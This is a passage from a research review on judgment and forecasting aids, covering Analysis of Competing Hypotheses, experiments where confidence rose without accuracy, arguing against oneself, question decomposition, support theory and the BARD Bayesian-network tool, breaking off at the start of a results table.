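This result warrants caution because students chose their own sessions instead of being assigned at random, and because the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Better decision makers might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a test of cognitive reflection. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that score and for grades. It also remained in a small but reassuring comparison of the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case, in which 50% of the trained and 86% of the untrained chose to race.

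The second problem is that withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, so the game could have led more students to withdraw just by making them more cautious. Lower confidence did not explain the effect statistically, but being unsure of a choice is different from disliking risk. Adding a case in which racing was the right answer would have separated better reasoning from greater caution.

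The result is still stronger evidence of transfer than most research on calibration practice offers, because the game and the case differed in subject and format. But the improvements were in bias scores and a single choice. Neither study collected forecasts, so neither shows that players would get better Brier scores, as people who took the CHAMPS KNOW course did.

### How the matrix works

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, is a procedure for working through a particular problem, so it doesn't depend on habits carrying over from a game. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to keep analysts from settling too early on a favourite explanation. It is one of a group of methods called structured analytic techniques, which US law has required intelligence agencies to use since 2004. British defence intelligence also recommends ACH in its handbook for analysts.

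The procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists every hypothesis and the relevant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst rates each cell from −2 (the evidence is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent), removes evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses, and adds up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the answer depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

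The total excludes positive ratings because evidence often fits several explanations, so an analyst can find plenty of support for a favoured hypothesis that is wrong. But ignoring support can also mislead. For example, a hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 loses to a hypothesis with no strong support and a single −1.

An invented example shows another weakness. A power station has shut down without warning, and an analyst considers three causes. Each cell gives the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, followed by an ACH rating. The last two rows are not part of ACH.

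| Evidence | Equipment fault | Operator error | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the alarm log is missing | 20% (−1) | 30% (−1) | 80% (+1) |
| Hackers threatened the plant that week | 20% (−1) | 20% (−1) | 80% (+1) |
| A first scan finds no malicious software | 95% (+2) | 95% (+2) | 30% (−1) |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Share of past shutdowns with this cause | 70% | 25% | 5% |
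| **Probability from Bayes' theorem** | **53%** | **28%** | **19%** |

ACH puts the cyberattack first and the other two causes level. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the cyberattack last. If the three pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the rule is

$$P(H \mid E_1,E_2,E_3) \propto P(H)\times P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid H)\times P(E_3\mid H)$$

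For an equipment fault this gives 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.0266. The figures for operator error and a cyberattack are 0.0143 and 0.0096, and dividing each by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the table. The evidence raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 19%, but attacks are so rare that a fault remains much more likely. The analyst could add a row for how rare attacks are, but the standard instructions give no guidance on base rates.

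### A test with 50 analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report a randomised experiment with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a half-day session and then had to use it on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

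The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which of the 12 the man had. Bayes' theorem gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so the third tribe was the best answer.

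In the ACH group, 36% chose that tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only 12% of the ACH group used the population shares, against 52% of the untrained group, which is expected because ACH leaves out base rates. Four out of five ACH users had ties between tribes. Most also ignored ACH's distinctive rule, which is to rely solely on evidence against each hypothesis. Only 5 of the 25 followed it, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Bayes' theorem also uses both, so combining them may have been better than following the rule.

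The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the untrained group. On average, the ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points per tribe and the untrained group's by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that ACH helps much on such problems, but only weak evidence that ACH does harm.

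ACH did help its users judge how useful each of the 12 clues was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the untrained group. But the ACH users who judged the clues well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who judged them badly. The rule for combining the ratings may have discarded the useful information in them.

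Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is plausible but not certain, because ACH is meant to stop people clinging to a favourite theory, and the participants had no reason to favour one tribe over another. An experiment in which analysts began with strong beliefs would be a fairer test of whether it does that.

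### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The researchers also tried correcting the same judgments mathematically after the analysts had finished. They first made each person's four probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible, so 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. A simpler method, dividing each probability by the total, cut it to 13. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging those of two or three people produced most of that gain.

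These figures are less impressive than they sound because the analysts' original estimates were so poor. An analyst who ignored the clues and said 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst after the first correction. Copying the population shares would have given an error of 9.5 points, about the same as the average of all 50. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, because it pulls estimates towards the middle, which here was fairly close to the correct answers.

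Averaging did rank the four tribes better than those shortcuts could. The order became more accurate as the groups grew, which did not happen with random numbers, and the population shares alone would have put the wrong tribe first.

Both corrections are easy to apply and need no training, but the first works only if the hypotheses cover every possibility and no two can be true at once. Another kind of correction uses an organisation's track record. Researchers who scored intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts found that they were underconfident and that making the probabilities more extreme could remove much of the error. This is the opposite of reading Ben's 95% as 80%, but both adjustments require enough resolved questions to show whether the forecasts are overconfident or underconfident.

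### Other tests of ACH

Some early evidence was more favourable for ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 comparison in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Dhami and colleagues summarise a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others, with only 24 participants, which found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of intelligence analysis but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with.

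Later experiments have mostly found no benefit from ACH. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested ACH against a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps, and neither improved accuracy. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), 191 law students investigated a criminal suspect. Students trained in ACH avoided bias no better than students who had only read about cognitive biases, but both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table, so the experiment is better evidence about teaching ACH than about using it correctly.

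Other researchers tested the table's layout separately by giving 161 people at a British university the same ready-made ratings as an ACH table, a table with the hypotheses in rows, or text. Only the table with hypotheses in rows made people less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. In a companion study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets received the ratings in an ACH table without instructions to apply the scoring rule. Two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a tool against confirmation bias would have little bias to correct.

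A critical review of six experiments concluded that ACH does little or nothing overall to improve judgment and may even harm it. Mandel worked on both the tribe experiment and the one by Karvetski and colleagues, so some of the negative evidence comes from overlapping teams, but other researchers ran the study of law students. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an online guide, reports second-hand that a 2025 experiment by Otzipka found that people using ACH were more confident about a suspect's guilt but no more accurate.

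### Transparency and review

Supporters also defend ACH as a way for analysts to show their reasoning. Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave "an audit trail". The textbook he later wrote with Randolph Pherson makes the same case for structured techniques in general. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), the book argues that writing out each step opens an analyst's thinking to criticism and brings disagreements to light early. Its evidence for the second point is what analysts have told Heuer and Pherson. A method could do all this without making an analyst's initial judgment more accurate, so the accuracy results don't refute this defense.

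The tribe experiment offers some direct but mixed evidence. ACH users left fuller records. Of the 25, 23 listed all the evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained group, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently from row to row, and nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Among untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check, every conclusion matched the reasoning before it.

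Dhami and colleagues take this as evidence against ACH's usefulness for auditing. But the researchers could compare the conclusion with the working for all 25 ACH users and only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts, so the tables did make it easier to catch mistakes. Whether that improves the final judgment depends on a reviewer who notices the mismatch and sends the analysis back, and the experiment had no reviewers. On group use, Dhami and colleagues cite a 2008 study of nine three-person student teams, in which confirmation bias persisted even though every team used a shared version of ACH. The study had no comparison teams working without ACH, so it can't show whether sharing the table helped.

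## Experiments in which confidence rose and accuracy did not

Filling in a table of hypotheses, reading a thicker file, or talking the problem over with a colleague gives an analyst a longer and more detailed case. Psychologists have measured confidence and accuracy in people who did such things, and in several experiments confidence rose while accuracy barely changed.

### More information

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the history of a real young man in four instalments. Eight of them were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. The first instalment was a few lines about the man's age, education and job, and the others covered his childhood, his student years and his adult life. After each one, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour and said how sure they were.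 Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Confidence rose at every stage, while accuracy stayed between 23% and 28%. The readers changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second instalment and about eight after the last, but the new answers were hardly better than the old ones.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found a milder version of the pattern among people who knew college football well. Participants predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams from six performance statistics, then received six more at a time until they had 30, according to psychologist Art Markman's account in The Health Care Blog, *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The table shows both experiments.

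| Task | Information | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical case | First instalment | 33% | 26% | 7 |
| Clinical case | Whole file | 53% | 28% | 25 |
| College football | 6 statistics | 68% | 63% | 5 |
| College football | 30 statistics | 79% | 67% | 12 |

The football fans' accuracy rose by four points, which justified a small rise in confidence, but their confidence rose by 11. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report the same imbalance in three studies. They suggest that people don't allow for how badly they use extra information.

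Confidence can rise without accuracy even when people choose their own information. In another experiment, eight horse-race handicappers picked the variables they found most useful and predicted 40 races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 of those variables. Their average accuracy did not change with more information, though three did worse and two did better. All eight became steadily more confident.

In all three experiments the same people answered the same questions several times, so some of the added confidence may have come from repetition. Hall, Ariss and Todorov avoided this in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) by comparing basketball fans who knew which teams were playing with fans who saw only statistics. The fans who knew the team names earned less money from real bets but still believed that the names helped them.

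Extra information can mislead by repeating what a person already knows. Suppose a fan thinks two teams are evenly matched, then sees a statistic that is twice as likely if the first team is going to win. The fan should now give that team a 67% chance of winning. Two more statistics point the same way with the same strength. If all three are independent, the right figure is 89%, but if they reflect only the same strong attack, it is still 67%. A fan who counts them separately in that case will be 22 points too confident, and the evidence will feel especially convincing because the statistics agree. Someone judging an AI risk could make the same mistake with three reports that rely on one expert survey.

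Theresa Kelly's *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (2015) covers 19 experiments with 10,895 people. Those who first predicted details of a sports match, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner. Thinking about the details seems to have made people give less weight to the most important information.

Information can still improve forecasts. Moore and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together as deadlines approached in the IARPA tournament, probably because the news arriving in those weeks bore directly on the outcome. In an older experiment in which people gave ranges for unknown quantities, more information made the ranges wider and the estimates better. Langbehn (2023), in *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, reports that careful reasoning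 did no harm compared with going by gut feeling. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so a clinician's confidence is only a slight guide to whether to trust that clinician's judgment.

### Explaining and discussing

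People can become more confident without learning anything new. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews studies in which people who had to explain why something might be true, or imagine it happening, then thought it more likely. Koehler argues that people do this by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they notice the facts that fit and neglect the alternatives, and the effect outlasts the exercise.

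The review is about confidence, so it doesn't directly show that accuracy failed to improve. But when one group explains why an event will happen and another explains why it won't, each becomes surer of the outcome it explained, and only one of them can be moving towards the truth. Asking people to write a detailed story of an AI takeover before they estimate its probability could have the same effect. The scenario module in the forecasting tournament may have avoided this by asking for best and worst cases instead of one story.

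In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had people talk to others before making a final decision alone. In two studies of sports predictions, talking made people more confident but no more accurate, and it improved neither calibration nor resolution. In studies of risky-choice dilemmas, people who met unanimous disagreement often kept their original answer without becoming less sure of it.

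Heath and Gonzalez doubt that people use conversation mainly to collect information. They think people use it to build a rationale, because a person who has to explain a choice to someone else puts together a case for it and then finds the case convincing. Their third study, which they call a preliminary test, supports this idea, since people who built a case alone also became more confident.

The tournament teams are a counterexample, because teamwork raised their accuracy more than their confidence. Minson and colleagues (2011) also found that pairs estimated quantities more accurately than individuals, and that pairs who discussed their estimates did better than those who only exchanged numbers. Asking about the reasons behind a partner's estimate improved accuracy more than explaining one's own, as one would expect if explaining mostly builds a rationale. Long-term dance partners who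 predicted their own competition scores gained nothing from working together, because both partners were too optimistic.

In later work by Minson, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, pairs lost their early advantage once everyone could revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The pairs were too confident to give much weight to outside advice, and would have been significantly more accurate if they had. Groups of four did no better than groups of two or three.

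Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why*, paired participants on paper, with no conversation, and took the more confident member's answer. These answers were more accurate than the better member's on questions that most people got right, but less accurate than even the weaker member's on questions that most people got wrong, because people feel sure of answers that others share, whether or not those answers are correct. Both effects were stronger when real pairs talked. An expert panel that gives extra weight to its most confident members will therefore do well only where the common view of the field is right, which nobody can check in advance for a new technology.

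### Spreading probabilities over outcomes

The most direct evidence on elicitation tools comes from Hu and Simmons's *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence*. Like Haran and colleagues, they expected that giving a full distribution would make people less sure. They ran ten preregistered experiments in which some participants had to divide 100% among a set of ranges. All participants then said how likely their best guess was to be close to the truth.

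People were overconfident to begin with. In one experiment with American football fans, 38% of the guesses came within five points of a team's actual score, but the fans thought on average that 61% would. Most of the experiments collected the guess before people spread probabilities across the possible outcomes, so that step usually raised their confidence but could not have made the guess more accurate.

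In the third experiment, a fuller test, 1,816 participants estimated what share of people preferred, for example, Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some spread their probabilities before they guessed and others afterwards. Compared with participants who did neither, both groups thought their guesses were four to five percentage points more likely to be nearly right, but spreading probabilities first did not make the guesses more accurate.

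Hu and Simmons then looked for the cause in two experiments on basketball scores, with 1,105 and 946 participants. Ticking every range that might contain the answer had no significant effect on confidence. Assigning probabilities to the ranges raised confidence by about five points, even for people who had ticked ranges first. Hu and Simmons think that people assign a high probability to the outcome they already expect, see that most of the others look unlikely, and conclude that their expectation was right.

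More than 60% of the people who did both exercises gave some probability to ranges they had just left unticked. That may explain why Haran and colleagues got wider ranges from this format. People could have put a few per cent in every box because they thought they were expected to, without becoming any less sure of their guess.

The effect is small, and one of the ten experiments showed no sign of it. The participants were members of the public answering online, and specialists following a protocol might behave differently. The added confidence may do no harm if a decision maker uses the expert's distribution and ignores how sure the expert feels. It is more dangerous when the expert then argues for the estimate in a meeting.

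### Arguing against oneself

If people become overconfident by building a case for what they already think, making them build the opposite case should help. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the opposite*, which reports two experiments with 150 people. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read mixed evidence on whether it deters murder, a setup that invites confirmation bias. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second experiment applied the same idea to the questions people choose when testing an impression of someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be fair did.

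Neither experiment had a right answer against which to check accuracy. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used general-knowledge questions that did, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. It analysed data from 68 people, who first answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options before choosing. The share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, although this rise alone was not statistically significant. Confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, so overconfidence dropped from nine points to three. The Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

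A second experiment, with 200 people, showed which kinds of reasons mattered. Each person chose an answer and then gave one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

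Calibration improved significantly only in the group asked for a contradicting reason alone. People in this group found the task hard, and 11 of the 66 mostly wrote supporting reasons instead. Those asked for one supporting and one contradicting reason tended to write a weak objection that depended on their supporting reason. A form with one box for arguments in favour and one for arguments against may therefore achieve little unless it also requires a thorough list, as the first experiment did.

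In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they wrote for their chosen answer, but at almost exactly zero with the strength of the first reason against it. They wrote down objections but hardly used them in deciding how confident to be in each answer.

Koriat and colleagues found that giving a supporting reason did not raise confidence, which fits poorly with Heath and Gonzalez. They suggest that people already think of such a reason when they answer, so writing it down adds nothing. Building a whole case for someone else to hear probably takes people beyond the reason they already had.

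Arguing against oneself can help specialists too. To test anchoring, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer told car experts someone else's figure for a used car, then asked them to value it. They found that the figure had less influence on experts who first listed reasons why it might be wrong.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they neglect counter-arguments and partly because they forget what they don't know. When they asked people to list their thoughts while answering trivia questions, those who thought more about missing information were less overconfident. Asking people to list the unknowns before giving their confidence reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative. It also lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been too sure, whereas Hubbard's calibration course seems to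 have lowered it on all subjects. On emerging technology, a list of unknowns may also be easier to write than a list of counter-arguments, because much of the relevant evidence does not exist yet.

Considering the opposite has not always worked. A preregistered 2023 study compared it with teaching people about bias and telling them about social norms, and found little evidence that it stopped people from choosing information they agreed with or judging it more favorably. The older successes came from fairly small samples, mostly of students, and from problems that take minutes. They support asking for counter-arguments as a low-effort precaution, but they don't show how much it would improve an estimate of a risk decades away.

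Feedback can also reduce overconfidence, but it has to be the right kind. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. The participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. In the first two experiments, neither telling them the right answers nor giving them ordinary feedback on their calibration corrected their overconfidence. Only a more elaborate form of calibration feedback, used in the third experiment, reduced it and led them to use the equation more.

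Someone designing a tool for technology risks can't offer that kind of feedback on the main question, but can still use counter-arguments, lists of unknowns and prompts to ask other people for their reasons. An organiser could also check for false confidence by randomly giving half the participants a version without the explanations or the discussion, then comparing the two groups on related short-term questions. If the full version raises confidence on those questions without improving accuracy, there is no reason to trust the extra confidence on the long-term ones. The same applies to an event that leaves its audience surer about AI risk.

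## Controlled tests of breaking a question into parts

Thinking about the details of a match made sports fans worse at picking the winner. Breaking a question into parts also makes people think about details, but a fixed rule combines them, so nobody has to weigh them by feel. Researchers first tested the method on quantities they could look up, such as a country's yearly petrol use.

### How errors cancel or multiply

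Suppose a country has 30 million cars, each drives 12,000 kilometres a year, and each kilometre takes 0.08 litres of petrol. The cars burn 30 million × 12,000 × 0.08 = 28.8 billion litres a year. Someone who knows only the fuel use might guess 36 million cars, which is 20% too high, and 10,000 kilometres, which is 17% too low. Her answer is still 28.8 billion litres. But if she imagines a richer country, she might guess 36 million cars and 14,400 kilometres. Both guesses are 20% too high, so her answer is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

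Independent errors rarely cancel completely, but they grow more slowly than shared ones. If three parts are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3) when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 8 when all three go in the same direction. Splitting a question therefore improves accuracy only if a direct guess would be further off than the product. The same holds for probabilities, including those in models of AI risk that multiply a chain of premises.

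### Tests on unknown quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly gave 151 people either a whole problem, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, or the same problem split into parts. People given the split version answered better, especially on problems they knew little about. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) found similar gains, and decomposition began to look like a safe choice for almost any estimate.

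MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalyzed the 1988 data and found that the benefit of splitting a question depended on the question. They measured error as a ratio, so if the truth is 100, an estimate of 50 or 200 has an error of 2 and a perfect estimate has an error of 1. On six questions with answers of more than seven digits, where people's guesses varied widely, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, direct estimates did better, with an error of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for split estimates.

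They then ran a new experiment with 280 people, whom they recruited through a university newspaper and randomly assigned to whole or split questions.

| Question (US unless stated) | True answer | Error, whole question | Error, split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
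| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

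Splitting the question into parts improved estimates for five of the six large numbers, though only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead.

Splitting made three of the four small-number answers worse, especially the one about Argentine immigrants. The split version of that question required an estimate of the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two, though in practice an analyst would look it up. Guesses at the parts also varied as widely as guesses at the whole, so people were multiplying several uncertain numbers instead of guessing one.

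People often misjudge large numbers because they have little feel for them. The 1975 paper reported that a radio station had received 66.5 billion cards, when the true figure was 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the misprint without question. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to be just as confusing, and gave the example of an American's one-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism in the next year. None of their ten questions tested this, so their results offer support only by analogy for breaking a tiny probability of catastrophe into parts.

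Splitting questions did not make people more overconfident. People who answered whole questions thought 39% of their estimates were within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who answered split questions expected 33% and got 9%. They were a little less sure, perhaps because working through the extra steps made them notice how much they didn't know. Splitting helped people avoid enormous errors, but it did not bring more of their answers close to the truth.

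In all these tests, the researchers supplied the parts. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* that people can also learn to make their own breakdowns, but a wrong fact in a breakdown could seriously bias the result. According to *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, a breakdown that makes a simple question complicated can lead to worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

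Decomposition can also help people estimate probabilities. To estimate the chance that a flight will be late, an organiser can ask for the chance of bad weather (say 30%), the chance of a delay in bad weather (80%) and the chance of a delay in good weather (20%). The combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. In two experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and through such conditional estimates. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students answered again. Combining the parts seems to have reduced random errors and overly extreme answers.

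### Listing more ways for something to happen

Asking about each possibility separately can also inflate the total. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) report that people judged the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes to be 58% on average. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73% for the same deaths. In this unpacking effect, listing more of the ways an event can happen raises its judged probability.

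Experts' probability estimates also depend on which possibilities are listed. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, but the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. The doctors knew that their answers should add up to 100%, so making probabilities add up doesn't remove the influence of the list.

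In another test, 52 expert physicians considered a man admitted with a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The physicians could not all have been right, whatever happened to the patient, so this error can be detected without knowing the outcome. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, those asked whether the same man would survive his hospital stay gave a probability of 78%, and those asked whether he would die gave 21%, for a total of 99%.

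Tversky and Koehler explain these results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a support value *s*, the strength of the evidence a person sees for it, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

People usually give a broad description less support than they give its parts combined when they consider each part separately. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) illustrates this with a student who must be studying one of four social sciences. Suppose each subject has a support of 10. The three alternatives to economics should have a combined support of 30, but someone who lumps them together as "not economics" might give them only 15. Economics would then get a probability of 10/25, or 40%. If the same happens with each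 of the other subjects, the four probabilities add up to 160%. When Koehler and colleagues had 115 people judge all four subjects, only seven gave totals of 100% or less.

Totals were higher still when the evidence fitted all four subjects. A statistics course led to higher totals than a French literature course, which suits none of them especially well. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people with strong evidence for one option look less carefully at the others. A briefing that makes several rival outcomes of a new technology easier to believe could therefore lead people to assign each a higher probability, even though only one can happen.

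Support theory predicts that the probabilities of two exhaustive options add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

Philip Tetlock, who ran the long study of political experts mentioned earlier, found the effect with scenarios. In experiments in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who worked through scenarios of possible futures gave probabilities that summed to more than 100%. The scenario module in the forecasting tournament, however, improved accuracy, perhaps in part because forecasters had to divide 100% among all the possible answers.

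An organiser can also lower an estimate by breaking the alternative into parts. Support theory predicts that a questionnaire with six routes to a disaster and one line for "no disaster" will produce a higher estimate of the risk than one with a single line for "disaster" and six ways of averting it. A longer list may still help by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, and suggest that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence.

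### A session with BARD

Even when people have the right parts, they may combine them badly. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* (Lichtenstein and MacGregor, 1984), college students who received a ready-made calculation did much better on one problem, but no better than untrained students on the next, when they had no help. A tutorial worked better, yet only 42% of answers on the first problem and 31% on the second came within ten percentage points of the correct answer. Arithmetic errors were common.

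A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and the arrows show what influences what. Every box has a table of probabilities, with one set for each combination of values its causes can take. When a user enters a piece of evidence, a computer does the arithmetic and updates the probabilities for all the other boxes.

BARD, short for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, lets groups without special expertise build such networks online. A team led from Monash University developed it with IARPA funding. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) explain the system with a training problem about Sam, a swimmer whose two samples tested positive for steroids. About 4% of weightlifters, 2% of runners and 1% of swimmers take steroids. The test misses 5% of users and wrongly flags 2% of non-users. Sam says her positive results came from an approved medicine, M879, which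 can trigger the test. The rules require 98% certainty for a ban.

A BARD session has six steps. At each step, the participants, called analysts, work alone and share their attempt under a pseudonym before they can see anyone else's. This procedure is borrowed from the Delphi method. A facilitator then assembles a group version, and anyone can go back and revise earlier work.

1. The analysts read the problem and list the hypotheses and the evidence.
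2. They choose the variables: the athlete's sport, whether she takes drugs, whether she takes M879, and the test results.
3. They draw the arrows. One runs from the sport to drug use, and others run from drug use and M879 to the test result.
4. They fill in the probabilities, either as percentages or as phrases such as "very likely". If they leave a gap, the software divides the remaining probability equally, so a question that nobody answered still puts a number into the model.
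5. They enter the evidence and watch the probabilities change.
6. They write a report, using a template and explanations that the software generates from the network.

In the fifth step, the network starts with a 2.33% chance that an athlete is cheating, the average for the three sports. Entering that Sam is a swimmer and that one sample tested positive raises this to 32.41%, and entering the second positive result raises it to 95.79%. Adding that she took M879 lowers it to 49.24%.

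The last figure is easy to check. In the model, people taking M879 test positive 98% of the time if they use steroids and 10% of the time if they don't. Of 10,000 swimmers on the medicine, 100 would be steroid users. About 96 of them would test positive twice, as would 99 of the other 9,900. Sam is therefore about as likely to be a steroid user as not, and her probability of being one never reached the 98% needed for a ban.

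### BARD teams against individuals

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the main test of the whole BARD system. The researchers randomly assigned 256 people either to work alone with Google's office software or to join one of 25 BARD teams of six to nine members. The BARD group took two hours of online training. The others studied a general guide to good reasoning, and the researchers later showed them pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve the problems.

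The participants worked on three problems over five weeks. The second, Kernel Error, tested whether people see that confirming one cause can make another less likely. For example, rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn, but once someone learns that it rained, the wet grass is no longer a reason to suspect the sprinkler. The third, Cyberattack, tested whether people give too much weight to two pieces of evidence that could share the same error. Trained markers gave points for correct probabilities and relevant reasons.

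| Week | Problem | Maximum score | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
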